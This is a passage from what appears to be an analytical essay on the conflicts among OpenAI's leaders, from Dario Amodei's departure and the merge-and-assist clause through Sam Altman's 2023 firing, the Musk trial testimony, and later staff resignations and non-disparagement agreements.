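Altman could in principle have kept both promises. Brockman and Sutskever could have had the power to remove him without running the company day to day, and neither account says they tried to use it. But Amodei had agreed to stay only if they were not in charge, and the power to dismiss Altman would give them a good deal of authority over him. Altman should have told Amodei about the pact when he made his promise, or as soon as he could afterwards. Amodei's complaint was about honesty, although he had wanted the promise in order to keep two rivals out of power.

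The next broken promise concerned what became known as the merge-and-assist clause of OpenAI's charter, which the company published in April 2018. In the charter, OpenAI warned that the final stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Brockman had made much the same argument to Musk in January 2018, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He and Amodei seem to have wanted the same thing on this point.

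The clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help, so if OpenAI distrusted all of its rivals, it would never have to help one.

In 2019, OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve the clause, and Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. According to Farrow and Marantz's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him, and Altman acknowledged it only after Amodei made another colleague confirm it. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange.

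Eighty percent is an exaggeration, because most of the charter concerned other things, and OpenAI could still have stopped competing with a rival, or lent it staff, without a merger. But OpenAI itself had described the promise as a willingness to merge. Its March 2019 draft announcement of the for-profit arm said the company would merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received reduced payouts or nothing. Giving Microsoft a veto conflicted directly with that commitment.

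If the account is accurate, this is the clearest case of distrust in the story, because Amodei had asked for a specific policy, Altman had agreed to it, and the contract differed from what they had agreed. But the account depends mainly on Amodei, and Hagey and Jin don't mention it. Altman's failure to remember is neither a denial nor an admission. He may have carelessly overlooked a late change to a long contract rather than lied.

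A vote from the same period is similarly disputed. Karnofsky, then a director, objected to the plan for a "capped-profit" company, which would limit investors' returns and pass anything above the limit to the nonprofit. He thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit's share. Farrow and Marantz report that notes from the time show that he voted against it, and that OpenAI recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt an investigation. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and produced the official minutes. Both sides rely on documents from the time, but if somebody did change the vote, they would have done so in the minutes. Karnofsky had by then married Daniela Amodei, so he was not a neutral witness either.

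The last episode of this kind came a few months after November 2019. Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. He said he had heard it from a senior executive, so Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having made the claim. The story is almost the same in both investigations, though the Amodeis or people close to them may have been the source for both. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused the pair only of "political behavior".

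None of this establishes whether the Amodeis had encouraged complaints. If they had, they were using what Hirschman called voice, which means trying to change an organization by speaking up. The board was the proper place to do that, but Altman may still have had reason to see it as a campaign because Karnofsky sat on the board.

### Power and credit

Much of the fighting had no visible connection to safety. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and OpenAI then dismissed 10 to 20 percent of its 60 employees. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. One of the people fired later co-founded Anthropic.

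A longer struggle followed over the language models that eventually led to ChatGPT. Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, had laid the groundwork for them, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Amodei, then research director, was determined to keep him out. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, told Altman she would rather step down than let Brockman in. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed the reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified to find himself used in a fight between executives. Brockman and Altman gave in.

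Amodei also felt that he did not get enough credit. Hagey and Jin report that he resented Brockman for discussing the charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had, and was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. In 2019, Amodei asked to be promoted to vice president of research, and Altman agreed. In an email that November, Altman told the board that Amodei would report directly to him, would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

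People other than Altman also complained that Amodei was difficult. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, reports that some former colleagues found him abrasive and his long memos heavy-handed. Some at OpenAI thought he was using safety to take control of the company. He already had a great deal of control because OpenAI had given his GPT-3 project between 50 and 60 percent of its computing power, but he did not decide when to release models, whom to hire and fire, or how the company presented itself.

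By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had shown the review to Altman beforehand, and Altman had called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. Hagey and Jin don't say which procedures he meant. If they were safety checks, the quarrel was partly about policy.

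In late 2020, when a group was already forming around Amodei to start a new company, Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

In a memo to the board before Altman's removal in 2023, Sutskever wrote that Altman had failed to take a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In sworn testimony in October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he did not know Amodei's conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

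Sutskever was not neutral. Amodei had not wanted him in charge in 2018, and Amodei's control of all research would have come at Sutskever's expense. Sutskever also still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had little wish to defend Altman, whom he had accused in the same memo of a consistent pattern of lying. His testimony is therefore useful evidence that someone could distrust Altman and still think Amodei was asking for too much. It is weaker evidence of what Amodei asked for, because Sutskever admitted that he lacked precise knowledge and had taken much of the memo from Mira Murati without checking it.

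### How Amodei's explanation changed

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the technology's wider dangers and opportunities. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Read on its own, the memo makes it look as if he left over a difference of vision.

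His public explanations later shifted towards trust. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model, which could describe either a technical aim or a criticism of OpenAI. By 2025 he was openly criticizing OpenAI's leaders. He told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, and that working for someone dishonest means "contributing to something bad". But he still made the argument about policy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, reporting the same interview, noted his complaint that people above him had made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and model releases.

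In early 2026, after OpenAI took a Pentagon contract while Anthropic was fighting with the department over military uses of AI, Amodei told colleagues in a Slack post that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that he had often seen such behavior from Altman. That June, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the interview with Chang, he said there had been valid disagreements about safety at OpenAI, as there are at Anthropic, but that these alone were "not sufficient to leave". He found it hard to stay because he felt he could not trust the company's leaders or believe their stated reasons for doing the work. He said there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

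This is almost exactly the distinction between disagreement and distrust, and it comes from the man who led the most important of these splits. He drew it at a convenient time, though, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sells itself as trustworthy, so it gains when its chief executive calls a competitor dishonest. Hagey and Jin report that its staff spoke of their brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

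In 2025 and 2026, Amodei was probably saying in public what he had already thought in private, rather than inventing the complaint for that purpose. In the notes that Farrow and Marantz obtained, which also describe the confrontation over the supposed plot, he had written that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He does trust at least one competitor. He told Chang that he had known Hassabis for 15 years, considered him trustworthy and swapped safety ideas with Google all the time. Eleven years after OpenAI's founders started the company to keep AGI out of Hassabis's hands, Amodei, who now led its main rival, trusted Hassabis more than he trusted OpenAI.

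OpenAI replied in 2025 that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves" to develop. A spokesperson added that the company's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Policy, honesty or power

The spokesperson's point about Anthropic is strong, because what a founder does at his next lab is one of the better tests of why he left the last one. Anthropic set out to build leading language models, as OpenAI had. By mid-2025 it had taken $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google and was earning revenue at a rate of nearly $4.5 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with a company that is three-quarters public good. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an early investor, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to run a very small company and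 now ran a normal one. Anthropic did adopt unusual rules about who controls it. Amodei says its example pushes other labs to be safer, but critics who blame it for speeding up the race reject that claim. Still, the two labs ended up with much the same policy on the central question of whether to build the most capable models and sell access to them. This suggests that the split was not mainly about that question, although five years of competition for money and customers would have pushed almost any lab the same way.

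More trust would have settled only some of the disputes. If Altman had kept the merge-and-assist clause intact, Amodei would have had his main safety demand. But trust would not have resolved the argument over telling the public, the idea of selling AGI to nuclear powers, or the territorial fight over who worked on the language models.

The timing also supports the complaints about honesty. Amodei objected to Altman's promises in 2018 and to the Microsoft provision in 2019, long before he had a company to promote. Clark told Big Technology that by the end the group was spending half its time trying to convince other people at OpenAI of its views, so Amodei and his colleagues had tried for years to change OpenAI from within before they left.

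Amodei had also won many of his disputes over policy, staffing and status. OpenAI abandoned the plan to sell AGI to governments, Brockman stayed off the language project, and Altman gave Amodei the title and publicity he asked for. If these issues had been all he cared about, he would have had less reason to leave in 2020 than in 2017. His worst unresolved grievances were about whether Altman had been honest with him, which fits his later claim that distrust was the deciding reason he left.

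The main evidence against this reading is what he demanded before he left. He asked to report to the board and not to work with Brockman. In public accounts, at least, he didn't ask for outside audits or for Microsoft to give up its veto. An ambitious executive who wanted more power would have made the same demands, but so would someone who no longer believed what Altman told him and wanted a way around him.

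## The firing and return of Sam Altman in 2023

One of Dario Amodei's last demands at OpenAI was to report to the board instead of to Sam Altman. Three years later, in November 2023, the directors decided they could not rely on what Altman told them either, and fired him. He returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him gave up their seats. Most of the evidence about those days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

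The directors had this power because a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, even though Microsoft had by then invested billions in its for-profit arm. A nonprofit has no owners who can overrule its directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that nonprofit directors choose the chief executive, judge his work, and may dismiss him if he is not advancing the mission, but do not run the organization themselves. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and by his own estimate at least $300,000 in all, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His account of a board's duties is fairly conventional, but his criticisms of OpenAI deserve more caution because they assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

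OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they depended on his candor to oversee him. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, testified that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. She and Helen Toner did not work at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met. The directors also could not simply test a model themselves. Toner said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

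### What the directors said they were not told

Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. She did not invent this account for the trial, since she had already given it in a May 2024 interview, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, but she and Toner agree on this point.

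Toner was also concerned that the board had not been told in advance about a release of GPT-4. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a series of daily reports on the trial, she learned that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review risky models before release. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing. Microsoft's failure to get approval is weak evidence against Altman, though directors responsible for overseeing safety would expect to hear about it from him.

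Some of the complaints had little to do with candor. Zilis disliked a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Greg Brockman had invested. Both had disclosed their interest to the board and did not vote on the deal. Her objection, that OpenAI would be betting heavily on an unproven technology, did not depend on distrusting Altman.

None of these incidents, including Altman's failure to mention a product launch, proves that he lied. Toner concluded from them only that he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". McCauley went further, saying that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Futurism reported that when Musk's lawyer put this accusation to Altman on the stand, Altman replied that he had not heard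 her testimony.

### Sutskever's memo

Executives also had complaints. In a document dated September 30, 2022, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast. She objected that the company's most-cited goal was to bring in $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't care how. She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she wouldn't hear them from others. She apparently gave the document to Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

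In his October 2025 deposition, the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for "at least a year". He would not call this planning, because it had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of departures in 2023. Six directors remained, including Altman and Brockman, so the other four had a majority only if they all voted together.

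Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence for the board, which sounds more deliberate than the sequence in the deposition. According to the deposition, he discussed his concerns with Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and one or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo. Reuters also reported that he had talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time", so the idea was certainly not new, even if he had compiled the file recently.

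On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak and believed that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which his lawyers had not given to Musk's side by the time of the deposition.

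In October 2023 Toner published a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safety protections and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman told her it worried him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman. This makes it harder to see the four directors who removed him as a faction that had long agreed about how to run OpenAI.

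### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told him by video call the next day. The public notice said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner later said there was no single cause. She and her colleagues had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to their oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

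The directors had prepared poorly for the reaction to the firing. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and he said afterwards that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. The remaining executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that she put it even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that this was not such a case.

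Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, and the directors had chosen her to replace him. But she testified that she wanted him to stay on as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that nobody could trust the board's process. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. She told him the directors didn't care if everyone quit, as long as his hand was not "on agi". That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

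By Toner's account, Murati wouldn't serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and failed to see that her own support would have done so. Toner said Murati wanted to know which way the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati also seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had significantly influenced their decision. Toner lost her board seat over these events and has an obvious reason to blame someone else for the failure. But Field, who had seen the text messages and other exhibits, also thought Murati's documents mostly made her account more confusing.

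More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them all. The signatories objected to how the board had removed Altman and to its decision to replace Murati. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. He told the jury that he had feared the turmoil would destroy the company and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman returned on Tuesday, November 21.

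The letter's 750 signatures are good evidence that employees wanted OpenAI to survive and trusted the board even less than they trusted Altman, but not that they thought he was honest. The directors had given employees almost no specifics to judge, and Sutskever signed the letter within days of accusing Altman of habitual lying. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. After Altman returned, she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

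### The attempt to merge with Anthropic

On the weekend after the firing, OpenAI's board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders, who had left OpenAI in 2020, in charge of the company. Sutskever testified that Anthropic and Toner were in contact about the proposal, though he did not know who had approached whom. Toner told the other directors about it on a call, and they then spoke with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He was very unhappy about the proposal, but said that none of the other directors opposed it and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

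Toner disputed this after the deposition became public. In a reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. Sutskever was under oath and Toner was posting on social media, but she was describing her own attitude, while he was recalling other people's two years after a chaotic weekend. Neither denies that the call took place. It is impossible to tell who is right about the mood on the call without notes or another director's account.

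In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer implied that the directors had been acting for a rival. She asked Sutskever about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy, which he knew about only vaguely, and about Holden Karnofsky's links to both that organization and the Amodeis. That theory does not easily explain the actions of Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for a year and hated the idea of a merger. It seems more likely that the directors, who had just lost their chief executive and were about to lose their staff, called the only other people who knew how to run such a company and also distrusted Altman.

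The proposal resembled the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter, which committed OpenAI to helping a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. But nobody claimed that Anthropic was that close, and the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever did not know what the practical obstacles were. One may have been Microsoft, which in 2019 had secured the power to block a merger. Removing Altman was not enough to reunite the two groups. They had different investors by then, and Sutskever, who distrusted Altman as much as anyone, did not want to merge with Anthropic.

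### The law firm's review and the trial

After Altman's return, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of the committee's members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, but was too far removed to judge the investigation. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. If she is right, the review could do little to show outsiders whether the directors had judged Altman fairly.

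Altman answered the accusations under oath at the trial. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, and he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. He also said that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Even if he did not intend to deceive the directors, they may often have had a wrong or incomplete picture of what the company was doing, which would have been enough to stop them from overseeing it. But if the misunderstandings were honest, Altman was guilty of poor communication, and better reporting rules might have fixed the problem.

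On May 18, 2026, the jury rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for two hours. The jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline to sue, and they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk promised to appeal.

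The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had been dishonest. A ruling on the merits might not have decided that either, because Musk was suing over what OpenAI's leaders had done with a charity, while the directors had fired Altman over what he told them. Musk's lawyers brought up the firing largely to damage Altman's credibility. The trial's main contribution to the question of trust was the documents and sworn testimony it put on the record.

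### How the distrust spread

Much of the directors' distrust came from secondhand accounts. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, including texts between Altman and Brockman. He wrote that Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he never asked Brockman about Murati's claim that Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

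In the memo, Sutskever had suggested several people for the directors to interview, including the research executive Bob McGrew. He did not know whether anyone had interviewed them, and did not recall the directors discussing it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". He did not say he had changed his mind about Altman.

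Relying on secondhand reports can lead a board to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a director thinks it equally likely that Altman did or did not lie about something, and that Murati would be three times as likely to report a lie if he had told one than if he hadn't. Her report should raise the director's confidence that he lied from 50 to 75 percent. If Sutskever then reports the same lie, and he is equally reliable and saw it for himself, that confidence should rise to 90 percent. But if he is only repeating Murati, it should stay at 75 percent.

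The directors did have other evidence. Toner and McCauley had seen for themselves how little Altman told the board, and they had spoken with Murati as well as reading Sutskever's version of her complaints. Screenshots are better evidence than gossip, although the person who picks them can leave out context. Sutskever had firsthand knowledge of at least one episode in the memo, in which he said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati made the same complaint when she testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The case against Altman was stronger than the weakest parts of the memo, but the directors could have made it much stronger by talking to the people the memo named.

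The directors' distrust of Altman made it difficult to check the claims against him, because most of the people they could have asked worked for him and might have told him. If they believed he could shut down the inquiry, keeping it secret was reasonable, but it meant acting on unchecked claims. It also left them with little evidence to show the staff, who then had to decide whether to believe a board that would not explain itself. Murati could have vouched for the evidence but chose not to.

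Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Musk's lawyers presented their testimony because it hurt Altman. But Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he could lose a lot of money if his testimony damaged the company. He had also made his accusations privately in 2023, before he had a rival company to promote.

### Distrust, disagreement and the safety review

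The directors' demands suggest that they acted out of distrust. They replaced Altman with Murati, who had been in charge of the company's technology, and in their testimony they did not describe asking her for slower releases or a different research plan. Most of Toner and McCauley's complaints would have gone away if the directors had been able to rely on Altman to tell them everything important. At least some of Murati's complaints would have remained, because an honest chief executive could still chase revenue and change priorities every week. She said the trouble continued after Altman came back, when he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

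Some of the complaints were also written down before Altman was fired. Murati's 2022 document is the best example because she wrote it for him more than a year earlier, with no public audience in mind. But it is mainly about focus, revenue and her authority, so it is better evidence of a quarrel over management than of lying. Sutskever's memo explicitly accuses Altman of lying, but he wrote it to get Altman dismissed. The protagonists' later actions add little evidence. Toner and McCauley never ran a lab, and Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

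Toner and the executives had one substantive disagreement, over whether OpenAI's mission could ever require letting the company collapse. They would have disagreed about this however much they trusted each other. But the argument came after the dismissal, so it does more to explain why the two sides could not settle than why the board fired Altman.

The hardest incident to classify concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that same November. Altman told Murati that the legal department, then headed by Jason Kwon, had said the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati checked with Kwon. Asked in her deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no. Toner testified that Altman also told the board no review was necessary, and that OpenAI released the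 model without one. Sutskever devoted part of his memo to the episode but had never spoken to Kwon. He admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

The dispute was about both safety and honesty, but these were separate issues. If Altman had told Murati that the lawyers wanted a review and that he had decided against it, she would have had no reason to doubt his word, and they could have argued about whether the model was risky enough to need one. If the lawyers had said that no review was necessary, Altman would have been telling the truth, though a cautious director might still have wanted one. Misreporting the lawyers' opinion would be dishonest even if GPT-4 Turbo was harmless. When Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had skipped the review and misled people about it, Schizer said that a board could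 not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Murati said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she had been asking him to lead with clarity and not undermine her ability to do her job. This counts against the popular idea that the firing was a revolt by people who wanted to slow AI down. But management and safety are hard to separate when a manager may have misreported whether a safety check applies. The check gives no protection if the person who wants to release the model can avoid it by citing advice that the lawyers never gave.

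Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have told him something different from what he told Murati. Murati could find out only by asking Kwon herself, and the directors apparently never asked him. If the lawyers had sent their opinion to the Deployment Safety Board in writing, nobody would have had to rely on Altman's account of it.

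## Resignations and public warnings since 2024

After Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, employees who still doubted him could leave, or stay and complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and asked when each improves a failing organization.

### How exit can weaken voice

Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railway stayed inefficient even though its customers could switch to trucks. He suggested that competition made it worse. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, and they would have complained the loudest if they'd had no alternative. The managers could afford to lose them because the government covered the losses. Public schools can decline in the same way when the parents who would have fought to improve them move their children to private schools.

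Hirschman argues that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave, so people who have no way out are easy to ignore. He also argues that loyal members will usually try to fix an organization before they give up on it.

Staff threats to quit had already proved effective at OpenAI. They helped end the plan to sell AGI to governments and helped bring Altman back, and in the second case hardly anyone had to leave.

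Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully escape an organization that harms the public. A researcher who quits an AI lab is in as much danger from its models as before. Leaving may therefore do little good unless the lab needs her work or she campaigns from outside. In early 2024, OpenAI's contracts made campaigning expensive for researchers who left.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

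In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

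The sources also said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units of computing power then and 400 two years later, the team's 20 units would have been 5 percent of the total.

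OpenAI could in theory have kept its promise by delivering most of the computing power at the end of the four years. But it disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year in, after both leaders resigned. The company said it was integrating the researchers into its other teams to help it meet its safety goals. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team had received.

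Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts that month. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman and Altman defended OpenAI's safety record in a longer joint statement, but said there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI.

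Leike described a dispute over priorities. He didn't accuse anyone of lying, and his posts didn't mention the 20 percent. If Kahn's sources were right, Leike also had good reason to complain of a broken promise, since more computing power was the main thing OpenAI had offered his team.

### Contracts that kept former employees quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He may have meant that its leaders would break their word, or only that they would be reckless.

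The following month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. His willingness to give up that much money to speak freely is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right about OpenAI.

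Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove he knew, since chief executives sign many long documents. But the problem went beyond the wording of the documents, because in two cases that Piper reviewed, the company had given departing employees only seven days to sign complicated paperwork.

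Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. It also removed the terms from its standard exit paperwork.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. In July 2024, after Oliver Habryka raised the matter on LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's version was much milder, because employees who turned down severance pay gave up only money they had not yet earned.

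These agreements let a lab avoid criticism from employees who leave. They also make earlier departures harder to interpret, because an OpenAI employee who left quietly before May 2024 may have had no complaints or may have agreed not to voice them.

### The Right to Warn letter and the court brief

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. They asked companies to

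- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism; and
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last of these is hard for any company to accept, because an employee could misjudge both the danger and whether the other channels had failed. The signatories conceded that labs have legitimate secrets to protect. OpenAI, which already had an anonymous hotline, replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, so at least some of its staff did not feel safe criticizing it openly. In 2025, California passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers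 who report catastrophic risks, but it mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A researcher who trains models may not qualify.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI was then planning to end its nonprofit's control over the business. The twelve said that the company's leaders had cited this control when recruiting them and reassuring them about its mission, and that giving it up would therefore break a promise to staff as well as to the public.

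One of them, Todor Markov, went further in a sworn declaration and called Altman "a person of low integrity". Markov believed that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements, and concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things, including his commitment to OpenAI's charter. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, so he had an interest in discrediting a competitor. Still, his declaration shows how a company that tried to silence critics could lose the trust of people who had no objection to its research.

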